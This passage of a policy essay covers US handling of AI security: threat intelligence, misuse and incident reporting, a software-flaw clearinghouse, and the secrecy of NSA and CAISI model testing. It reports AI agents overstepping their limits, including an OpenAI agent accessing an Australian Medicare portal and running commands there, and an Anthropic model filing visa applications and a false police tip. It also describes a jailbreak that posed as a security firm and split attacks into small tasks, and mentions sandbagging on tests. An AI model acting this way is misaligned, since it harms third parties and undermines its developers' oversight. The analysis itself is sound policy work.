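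Published estimates are easier to check than secret ones. CAISI, for example, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and got less favourable results than DeepSeek had reported. In the late 1950s, secret American estimates greatly overstated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would soon have, and fear of a "missile gap" helped speed up the American build-up before satellite photographs showed that the gap did not exist.

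Good intelligence could have the opposite effect. If the CIA told Larkfield that Lanhai's next model had failed in training, Larkfield could test Heron for longer with less risk of falling behind. But the unit reportedly exists to help American companies keep their lead, so it has more reason to pass on news of a Chinese success than of a failure. The CIA could partly correct for this by regularly publishing a short unclassified estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models, which outside researchers could compare with their own tests.

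### When the product is a security asset

American developers sell closely related models to the public and to the government, which makes it hard to separate defence from commerce. If Larkfield uses Lanhai's method to improve Heron, the NSA gets a better tool for finding software flaws, and Larkfield also gets a better product to sell. Executive Order 14086 allows agencies to collect trade secrets for national security but not for commercial advantage, and an official could truthfully describe this case as serving either purpose.

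A broad idea of self-defence doesn't help decide which intelligence about foreign competitors to share. In *The Ethics of Economic Espionage*, the philosopher Ross Bellaby treats intelligence as permissible when it is a form of self-defence, and includes economic strength and technological advancement among the things that people need to protect. On that view, almost any secret about a strong competitor could count as defensive. A more concrete reason to treat models as security assets is that a foreign government could use a stolen one to attack American networks. That is a reason to guard Heron, but Larkfield can do so without knowing how Lanhai trains its models.

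Defence contractors offer a partial precedent. The Pentagon can tell an aircraft maker how a Russian missile finds its target so that the company can build a jammer. The company profits from the contract, but it can't sell the jammer to the public, and the contract limits how it may use the secret. Larkfield could in principle limit Lanhai's method to a government version of Heron. But training a separate frontier model for one customer would be very expensive, and the engineers who worked on it would still know the method when they returned to the commercial version.

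Officials would do better to sort intelligence by its content than by its purpose. They could share intelligence about attacks on a company and dangerous abilities in foreign models, but not about training methods, prices or product plans. Under that rule, Larkfield would learn about the stolen passwords and the weakness in its filters. Larkfield, its American competitors and the companies that maintain hospital software would all learn about the model due in June, so no single company would get a head start. Information about the training method would stay inside the government, where it would still be useful. For example, if Lanhai can train a model at half the cost, American limits on chip exports will slow it down less than officials had assumed.

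This rule could do harm if a Chinese company made a breakthrough that American developers could not match. In that case, a president who wanted to share the method could amend the executive order and set limits like Cohen's. Congress and the companies that did not receive the method would at least know the new policy.

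## What companies report to governments

Governments also receive information from AI companies, which report spies and criminals who misuse their models, software flaws that the models discover, and harm done by the companies' own agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). Few American laws require these reports.

| Subject of the report | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Legal force in the United States |
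|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by spies or criminals | The company's own judgement | Police, security agencies and victims | None | Voluntary |
| Software flaws | A model finds a flaw | The software's maintainers and the Treasury's clearinghouse | None in the executive order | Voluntary |
| Misbehaviour by a company's agents | Any "incidents involving their models" | The Super Intelligence Force and the people affected | "Immediately" | A White House demand with no stated penalty |
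| The gravest incidents | A definition in state law | A state office | 15 days in California | Binding, with fines |

### Misuse by spies and criminals

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and traced it to hackers it judged to be working for the Chinese state. They had told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm, and had split their attacks into small tasks that looked harmless. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

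Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned the accounts, warned victims and worked with the authorities. It published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the hackers. Security researchers complained that the report left out technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. Anthropic may have given those to officials privately, but the public report showed other companies only that such attacks were possible and gave them little help in checking whether they were victims.

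A company can learn about a foreign operation even when its model refuses to help. In February 2026 OpenAI described a ChatGPT user whom it linked to Chinese law enforcement. The previous October, the user had asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which described a large campaign of fake accounts and harassment against critics of the Chinese government. The public learned of this about four months after the first request, but Japanese officials could have used the information much sooner.

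No general federal law requires companies to report cases like these, although online services must report child sexual abuse material they find. Privacy law generally stops communications providers from handing customers' messages to the government without a court order or similar demand, except in emergencies and a few other cases. How far those rules apply to chatbots is unsettled. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act's temporary protections mainly cover technical signs of an attack.

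Companies set their own thresholds for reporting users to the police, and these can be badly wrong. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who went on to kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Its staff had considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent threat. With a lower threshold, OpenAI might have alerted the police, but it would also have sent them the conversations of many people who were writing fiction or venting, all of which officers would have had to sort through.

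### From a software flaw to a patch

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury until 2 July 2026 to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would take part voluntarily. The order assigns the clearinghouse jobs ranging from searching for flaws to delivering repairs.

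Suppose Larkfield wants Heron to examine a free program that thousands of hospitals use to compress medical images. Larkfield first tells the clearinghouse, which checks whether another developer is already scanning the program. The order calls this deconfliction. It prevents three companies from sending the program's volunteers the same 400 reports.

Heron reports 400 possible flaws. Someone then has to validate them by reproducing each one on a test machine and removing duplicates and false alarms. Suppose 300 are real. The clearinghouse ranks these by how much damage an attacker could do, how many organisations run the affected version, and whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw. The program's maintainers write or approve the patches, and the clearinghouse helps get them to the hospitals. The hospitals need the patches quickly because an attacker can compare the old and new versions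 of a program, work out what the patch repairs, and attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

The order omits most operating rules. It doesn't set a deadline for validating a flaw or telling the maintainers, restrict who may see the list of unpatched flaws, or require companies to submit the flaws they find. Outsiders don't know how many flaws the clearinghouse has handled or how long hospitals and banks wait for repairs. The process would work poorly for a weakness in widely used cryptography, since replacing an encryption standard can take years.

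### More flaws than anyone can fix

Patching is likely to be the slowest step. Many important programs depend on a few volunteers, and the partners in Project Glasswing alone found more than 10,000 flaws. Suppose the volunteers who maintain the medical imaging program can fix five a week. They would need 60 weeks to fix Heron's 300. Security researchers commonly give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and in that time the volunteers would fix about 65. Larkfield would then have to publish the other 235, which would help attackers, or keep them secret while somebody else found them with another model.

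Ranking the flaws by severity makes this less dangerous. If only 40 are serious, the volunteers can fix those in eight weeks. Larkfield could also send a tested patch with each report. If the volunteers could then review 20 patches a week, they would finish in 15 weeks, a little over the usual limit. They would still need to check every patch, because a careless repair can break the program or introduce a new security flaw.

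Bad reports also take up the volunteers' time. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool built into a vast number of devices, stopped paying for reported flaws in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written submissions. Validating reports before they reach the volunteers may be the clearinghouse's most useful service, more so than finding additional flaws.

### When the government would rather keep a flaw

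Intelligence agencies use unpatched software flaws to break into foreign computers. The United States decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. An agency that learns of a new, non-public flaw submits it with a recommendation, and other agencies normally have five business days to respond. If they can't agree, a board with members from the intelligence, defence and civilian agencies votes. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying against how widely people use the software and how much damage an enemy could do. If it chooses disclosure, the government tells the vendor, within seven business days where possible.

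The process was designed for far fewer flaws. The government disclosed 39 through it in the 2023 fiscal year. A board that debates each flaw individually could not review thousands that way.

Section 2(d) doesn't mention the process. If Larkfield has already told the maintainers about a flaw, the government gains little by keeping it secret, because the maintainers will patch it anyway. The risk that the government will keep a flaw secret is greater if Larkfield tells only the clearinghouse, or if the clearinghouse finds the flaw with its own tools. The 2017 charter also lets agencies handle some flaws outside the ordinary vote when an agreement with a private partner restricts disclosure, and agreements with AI companies might qualify.

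The NSA advises on the clearinghouse and runs the secretariat for the equities process, but its own hackers would also find a ranked list of unpatched flaws very useful. A company that suspected the agency of using its reports for attacks might stop sending them. Officials could remove much of that suspicion by adopting two public rules. Maintainers would hear of every validated flaw within a few days, and no agency could use a flaw that it learned of only through the clearinghouse. The second rule would not take away anything the agencies had before the clearinghouse existed.

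### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 (18 June in California, the date some accounts use), an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of a public model, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare statistics portal, which the agency Services Australia runs.

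OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company waited until 10 September to email an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public. According to the email, the model had got the server to carry out instructions without a password, read parts of its program files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patient records.

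Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. It confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and signals intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. It also reports that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman earlier that month and that Altman did not mention the breach.

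Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September and told Altman he was disappointed by the late notice. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised. OpenAI apologised a few days later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such cases. It had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a full account, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings. A brief warning in August would have let Services Australia fix the vulnerability while OpenAI continued investigating.

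Some researchers doubted that this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that archived code from the website directed visitors to a part of the service that required no login, so the agent may have just followed directions. Neither side had released the agent's activity logs. OpenAI's email makes the innocent explanation harder to accept, since a visitor who reads an open page doesn't normally create files on the server. Still, a reporting rule that depends on the word "hack" can be hard to apply when people disagree about whether one occurred.

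### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force with Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

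Its first case came four days after Trump announced it. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October 2026 that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them, and the model had not broken into its systems. An Anthropic model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September.

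The Force responded on 9 October with a statement to all AI companies. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full text. The Force's leaders wrote that companies must "immediately disclose" incidents involving their models, repair any harm, and cooperate with federal and state police. They said this was "not optional" and that they would not tolerate late notice. They did not define an incident, cite a law that required the reports, or name a penalty. A company that ignored the demand would risk angering the government, but officials might struggle to enforce it in court.

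The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That started a 120-day term, Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, so the term ends on 12 February 2027. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan relayed. Michael is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Until that system exists, companies face a demand to report but have no form for doing so.

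### When notice would have been due

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. New York has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

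The table applies each deadline to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, by which date OpenAI had certainly recorded it. In reality, the New York law and the Force's demand came too late to apply to the breach.

| Rule | Time allowed | Notice due | OpenAI's email of 10 September | Would the rule cover the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force | None ("immediately") | 12 August | 29 days late | Yes, as worded |
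| California, imminent danger | 24 hours | 13 August | 28 days late | No |
| New York | 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days late | Probably not |
| California, other incidents | 15 days | 27 August | 14 days late | Probably not |

OpenAI would have missed every deadline, but it probably broke no state reporting law. An agent that reads a foreign government's files and hurts nobody falls outside California's definition of a reportable incident. That definition covers death or injury caused by theft of a model's weights, tampering with them or loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely.

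All four deadlines also start when the company discovers the incident. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, 54 passed before the date in the table, and a shorter deadline would not have reduced them. To discover the breach earlier, OpenAI would have had to watch its agents while they worked, or at least review their records much sooner.

### Choosing the trigger and the recipient

The Force's demand has the opposite weakness to California's law, because almost anything could count as an incident involving a model. If one in a million of an agent's test runs included something odd, such as the agent trying to open a file it shouldn't, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, and an official who read them all might miss the one about a hospital. "Immediately" is also vague. Anthropic took roughly two weeks to report the visa applications, which is slow if counted from the first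 suspicious record but quick if counted from when investigators were sure what had happened.

Other cyber laws don't fill the gap. The 2022 federal law on reporting attacks against critical infrastructure, for example, requires the organisation that was attacked to report it. But the victim may not know about the attack, as Services Australia did not. When an agent breaks in undetected, its developer may be the only party with a record.

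None of the state laws would have required a report to Australia, and a Californian emergency official who received a report on 27 August would have had no duty to tell the Australian government. The Force at least expects companies to tell the affected organisations. OpenAI eventually did so, but its message went to an inbox meant for amateur bug hunters. Companies need to reach a person who can act, so governments have to publish a contact who answers at all hours and passes warnings on.

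A better rule would base reporting on what the agent did. If it got into someone else's computer without permission, the developer would have to tell the owner and the owner's national cyber agency within 72 hours of finding evidence, and send the details later. Under that rule, the Australian Signals Directorate would have heard by 15 August, a month before it did. Less serious odd behaviour could go into a quarterly summary. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that governments require frontier developers to disclose incidents on an ongoing basis, so at least one large company would probably accept a similar rule.

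### Fear of liability

A company that reports its own agent may be giving evidence to prosecutors. Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to get into computers illegally, and specifically mentions AI agents. The main federal law on hacking generally requires intent, so a developer that did not expect its agent's actions may have a good defence, but its lawyers will still want to study the facts before it reports to the government. Australian officials raised the possibility of a police investigation into the Medicare breach. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices.

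By November the Force had softened its approach, urging federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report flaws and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). It also asked for clearer reporting rules with less duplication. The proposal seems to be aimed mainly at companies that suffer AI-driven attacks, and it is unclear how much it would help a developer whose own agent carries out an attack. It is also hard to reconcile with the October statement, because a report that a company has no option to withhold isn't voluntary. Federal agencies also can't promise anything on behalf of state prosecutors, private plaintiffs or the Australian police.

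Aviation offers a more precise bargain. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a programme that NASA runs, and if they report within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Congress could offer AI developers similar terms, with no federal fine for an accidental breach that the company reports within 72 hours and the full penalty for one that it hides. Those terms would have given OpenAI's lawyers a reason to send the email in August. A company that reported a breach would still have to pay for the damage.

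## Who sees the results and who judges the testers

AI companies that discover an incident and government testers who find something dangerous in a model both have to decide whom to tell. Executive Order 14409 mostly lets officials decide who sees the results.

### Six audiences for one finding

Suppose that on 24 February 2027 officials test Heron, a fictional model from Larkfield, ten times against a practice network that imitates a water company's. Heron takes over the network in four of the runs. The officials also find that Heron's filters miss the attack when a user splits it into small requests. Trusted partners are due to get the model on 10 March and the public on 7 April.

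| Audience | What it could do | What it needs to know | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | Repair the filters or delay the launch | The exact requests and full records of the attempts | At once |
| CISA | Help water companies close weak points | The kind of system at risk and the release dates | Before 10 March |
| Allied governments | Protect their own water companies | The same as CISA | Before 7 April |
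| Congress | Change the law or the testers' budget | How many models officials tested, what they found and what companies repaired | Within months |
| Outside researchers | Look for mistakes in the test | The method, model version, token limit and number of attempts | After the repair |
| The public | Decide whether to buy or trust Heron | The result in plain words, and whether Larkfield fixed the problem | At release or soon after |

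Larkfield needs the most detail, because its engineers can't fix a filter from the score alone. If the NSA built the test from its own hacking techniques, it could still tell them in a tear line that the filters miss attacks split across several requests. CISA doesn't need the requests.

Members of Congress can see classified information without a clearance, but their staff need one. Agencies mostly brief the intelligence committees, and the committees that oversee NIST depend much more on what it publishes.

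Allies may have to wait for an American review before they can test new models. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's institute tested them, "because they're American companies". If the institute waited for the American review of Heron to end on 10 March, it would have four weeks to test the model before the public release. It might have a few days if a company finished its model closer to launch. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

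The public sees far less of the test results for AI models than for cars. ABC News compared AI testing with the work of the federal agency that crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets safety standards. The comparison has limits, because a report on Heron's filters might help someone attack a water company, while nobody can use a crash-test report to cause crashes.

### What CAISI has published since June

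On 9 June 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* called the order a pause while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, described it simply as an order to stop.

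A pause in publishing would have been reasonable while the agencies were still deciding which test results to classify, because CAISI might have published a figure in June that the NSA declared secret in July. That reason became much weaker once the agencies finished the framework in August.

Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote on 26 June to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and pointed out that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had shown American businesses the security weaknesses of Chinese models. He did not object to the NSA's new role and wanted the two bodies to work together.

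He had probably written to the right people. Reuters later relayed a report that in about April, two months before the order to stop, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI.

CAISI has since resumed some publishing. In July it released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and on 23 July it and UK AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3. It gave a public verdict on GLM-5.3 in September. It is also publishing methods again, and on 24 November it released draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February.

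This record seems to conflict with ABC News's statement on 8 November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". ABC News was most likely referring to research on American models. CAISI's predecessor published joint tests of new Anthropic and OpenAI models in late 2024, but all of CAISI's known assessments of individual models since June 2026 have been of Chinese ones. ABC News also reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the safety reports had stopped, so they evidently didn't think the two July assessments meant that publication had fully resumed.

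These reports still include American models for comparison, but with less detail than before. The GLM-5.2 assessment named the American models and gave each one's score. Two weeks later, the Kimi K3 assessment compared the Chinese model's 32.2% with an average of 76.2% for unnamed top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). That average is well above the best American score on the same test in the earlier assessment, so the unnamed group almost certainly includes stronger models than those tested before. But a hospital that uses an American model can't tell whether that model was in the group.

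There is no public evidence that Budd's letter caused the July publications. The administration wants the world to use American AI, so officials had their own reason to allow reports that Chinese models trail American ones. A reader who sees only the tests of foreign products will get a distorted picture of which models are dangerous, even if every number is correct.

### The framework the White House won't publish

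The White House has also withheld the rules for testing. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmark and threshold are classified but the framework itself is not. A White House official told Axios on 3 August that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it.

The next day officials explained the framework to invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The public had some reason to want to know how officials were checking such models, because OpenAI had confirmed weeks earlier that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face.

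*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy the same week. The criticism didn't change the policy, and on 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework, more than a month after finishing it. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* criticises the framework, based on leaks, for leaving out many of the main concerns about AI safety. Outsiders can't tell whether that criticism is fair without seeing the text.

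Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. In September it received 132 pages from Kratsios's office. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The group and the government then reached an agreement, but on 30 October Cairncross's office declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

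The Act allows agencies to withhold classified information, companies' trade secrets and internal deliberations. The exemption for deliberations usually protects drafts and advice, not a policy that the government has adopted. A court might therefore order officials to release the final text with some passages removed. For example, the framework's rules on storing a company's model could help a thief if they describe particular locks or computers, but its definition of a covered model would not.

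For now, the public learns about government reviews mostly from the companies. Google announced in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, and OpenAI confirmed that officials had reviewed Astra. A company can truthfully say that the government tested its model without disclosing the findings.

### The NSA as judge, customer and hacker

The NSA's director decides which models count as covered frontier models, and the agency also wants to use those models. In August, its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, asked for access to "all the models". Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean using a company's ordinary service, running a model on government computers or testing it on classified networks. Kosiba did not say which he meant or name any company.

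Defense One also relayed a New York Times report that the NSA was already using versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks, and was evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The NSA might label a model dangerous because of the same skill that makes it valuable to the agency.

These interests could distort a decision about Heron. The label starts the government's early-access period, so an agency that wants new tools early has a reason to set the threshold low. But it also has a reason not to anger Larkfield, which could withhold its next model. And if Heron finds flaws in software that foreign armies use, the NSA's hackers may prefer a slow, narrow release, because a wide one would help those armies find and repair the flaws.

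Outsiders cannot predict which of these pressures will have the most influence, and there is no public evidence that any of them has affected a decision. But even an impartial director could make mistakes, so the Federation of American Scientists objects to one official both setting and applying the standard.

The NSA could reduce the conflict by assigning different staff to judge models and to use them, but its work is hard to separate this way. David Imbordino, the head of its cybersecurity directorate, spoke in September about using AI to sort intercepted data, and Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* reports that his directorate handles both intelligence collection and defence.

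The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which is in a legal dispute with Anthropic. If the NSA designated an Anthropic model and passed over a similar one from OpenAI, Anthropic might suspect retaliation, and the agency could not disprove it without revealing classified scores.

The best argument for having the NSA test models is that the same work creates its conflicts of interest and gives it expertise. People who break into foreign networks for a living can judge whether a model's attack would work against a real target. Staff who use a model every day may also notice abilities that a short test missed.

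### Is CAISI a better judge?

| | NSA | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Hacking, network defence and foreign spying | Machine learning and test design, with weapons and intelligence specialists from other agencies |
| Clearance | Can run secret tests on its own secure computers | Leads unclassified tests and relies on other agencies for most secret ones |
| Independence | Wants to use the models, and belongs to a department in dispute with one developer | Has no spying mission, but depends on companies' goodwill and increasingly on the White House |
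| Openness | Keeps its benchmark and threshold secret | Publishes methods and some results for Chinese models |

CAISI has a better claim to independence because it doesn't need a model for its own operations. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and its agreements with developers are voluntary, so it has reasons to avoid embarrassing American companies.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices, ABC News reported. That adds to critics' fears about softened findings, though others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more attention and money. Extra money would help CAISI run better tests, but it would not help the public much if the same officials decided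 which results to release.

The NSA is better at judging whether a model could break into a defended network, and CAISI is better placed to explain a test to outsiders. Budd's suggestion that they work together is sensible as long as each records its own conclusion, because outsiders couldn't tell from a joint verdict alone where CAISI had disagreed.

### The case for secrecy

The arguments for keeping the NSA's benchmark secret also apply to CAISI's tests, because attackers can learn from the tasks and developers can train for them. Publishing results can also reveal weaknesses before developers fix them. If officials announced in February that Heron's filters missed attacks split into small requests, criminals could exploit that weakness until Larkfield fixed it.

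Even a bare score can point a criminal to the most useful model. This risk is greatest for open-weight models, because their developers can't screen users, yet CAISI still publishes their hacking scores. So fear of helping attackers can't fully explain why results for American models aren't published. Trade secrets are probably part of the reason.

Confidentiality also encourages companies to take part. Larkfield may be less willing to hand over an unfiltered model a month before launch if it expects the test results to appear in the press.

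### The case against secrecy

Tests contain mistakes, and people who didn't design a test are often better at finding them. CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 changed between two July reports, and readers could notice this only because both figures were public. If the NSA's benchmark has a similar inconsistency, a developer near the threshold could get the label because of it and never find out.

Secrecy also hides favouritism. Suppose Heron and a rival's model score almost the same, but officials label only Heron. Larkfield then faces pressure to accept a government review while its rival launches at once. The decision may be correct, since the rival's model may have done worse on a more important task. But Larkfield can't see the rival's score, and the public may not know that officials made a decision. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that such an arrangement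 is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for mistakes that openness could prevent.

Inaction is the hardest failure for outsiders to detect. If officials found the weakness in Heron's filters, told nobody and let the launch proceed, the lack of an announcement would look the same as a clean result. Researchers would also struggle to tell whether testing does any good. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) used public evidence to study how companies respond to outside evaluations, a method that can't work for tests that leave no public trace.

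Secrecy is easy to defend for weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet, but much harder to defend for the number of models tested and what officials did after the tests.

### Publishing summaries after a delay

CAISI could publish a short summary of every review 90 days after the model's public release. For Heron, that would be 6 July 2027. The summary could give the version tested, how long testers had access, the number of attempts, the general result and whether Larkfield had fixed the problems they found.

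Ninety days would give Larkfield time to make the repair, and the summary would still be useful after that. In British and American tests, open-weight models were at least four months behind the frontier in hacking, so a water company would get some warning before anyone could download a model as capable as Heron.

The schedule has to apply to every model. If officials can choose which summaries to publish, readers will again be unable to tell whether a missing summary means that testers found no problems or that officials hid them. When a weakness takes longer to repair, CAISI could publish the rest on time and state that it is withholding one finding. The main drawback is that customers who buy Heron in April would not learn about its problems until July.

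Congress has instead published conclusions and kept the sensitive evidence secret. In a report of 20 November on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published five findings and its recommendations, and put other material in a classified annex. In one of the public findings, the committee warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. Readers can't check any part of the argument that rests on the annex.

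### Cleared reviewers

In its October 2026 proposal, the Federation of American Scientists recommends that outside experts from federally funded research and development centres check the NSA's assessments. These centres are nonprofits that work mainly for the government. The proposal suggests candidates such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

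This is a good way to find technical errors without publishing secrets. It does less to address the NSA's conflicts of interest, because the centres depend on the government for most of their income. The Pentagon would choose the reviewers, and the NSA sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses that the proposal names. A reviewer who hopes to renew a contract may hesitate to say that its sponsor was wrong. The Energy Department's laboratories would be somewhat more independent, though they too belong to the government.

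An outside review also takes time. Repeating the ten attempts on Heron would take only two days if each lasted a day and reviewers could run five at once. But repeating the NSA's test would also repeat any mistake in its design. Reviewers need permission to choose some tasks of their own, and those tasks might take another week or two of the 30 days. They could save time by checking only borderline cases before release and the rest afterwards.

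The reviewers could also look for favouritism by comparing scores and labels with the companies' names removed. There are so few frontier developers that an expert might guess who made each model, but the expert would still notice if similar scores had led to different decisions. To deal with inaction, the reviewers would have to report to Congress as well as to the NSA.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a broader remedy, a body that would accredit and fund independent assessors, because companies often test their own models or pick the firms that do. This would suit unclassified tests better than it would suit the NSA's benchmark, since the main worry with unclassified tests is the company's choice of tester.

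### Open methods, secret questions

A tester can publish how a test works without publishing the questions, much as an examination board issues a syllabus and sample papers. Governments have begun to agree on methods: a network of ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, completed its first shared guidance in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

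Keeping some questions secret also lets testers detect training on the public ones. Suppose that CAISI randomly divides 200 equally weighted tasks into two halves and publishes one. If a model solves 80% of the public half and 60% of the secret half, the gap is 20 percentage points. The standard error of that gap is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.063, or 6.3 points

The gap is more than three times its standard error, so chance would rarely produce it. The developer has probably trained the model on the published tasks or very similar ones. If a model instead does much worse on the public half, it may have learned to fail those tasks to avoid the label.

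Even if the testing methods are public, officials could still change the pass mark once they know a company's score. The NSA could guard against that by publishing in advance a digital fingerprint of the document containing the secret test and pass mark. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the document, and changing even one character of the document produces a different code. A cleared reviewer could later recalculate the code to check whether anyone had altered the document. Officials would need to add a long random string to the document before calculating the code, because otherwise an outsider could try likely pass marks until the code matched.

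The federation's other October proposal is the easiest to adopt. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. A company that runs drinking water systems for a million people might qualify whether or not it had political connections. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about a model's abilities or the NSA's techniques, and a water company that officials turned down could at least cite the rule it thought they had broken.

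## How Britain, the European Union and China organise the work

British officials, like American ones, test frontier models by voluntary agreement with the companies. The European Union can order a company to give officials access to its model, though probably only once the model is on sale. In China a company needs official approval before offering a chatbot to the public, but the published tests mostly cover the content of the chatbot's answers, with little on dangerous abilities.

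### Britain's institute works by consent

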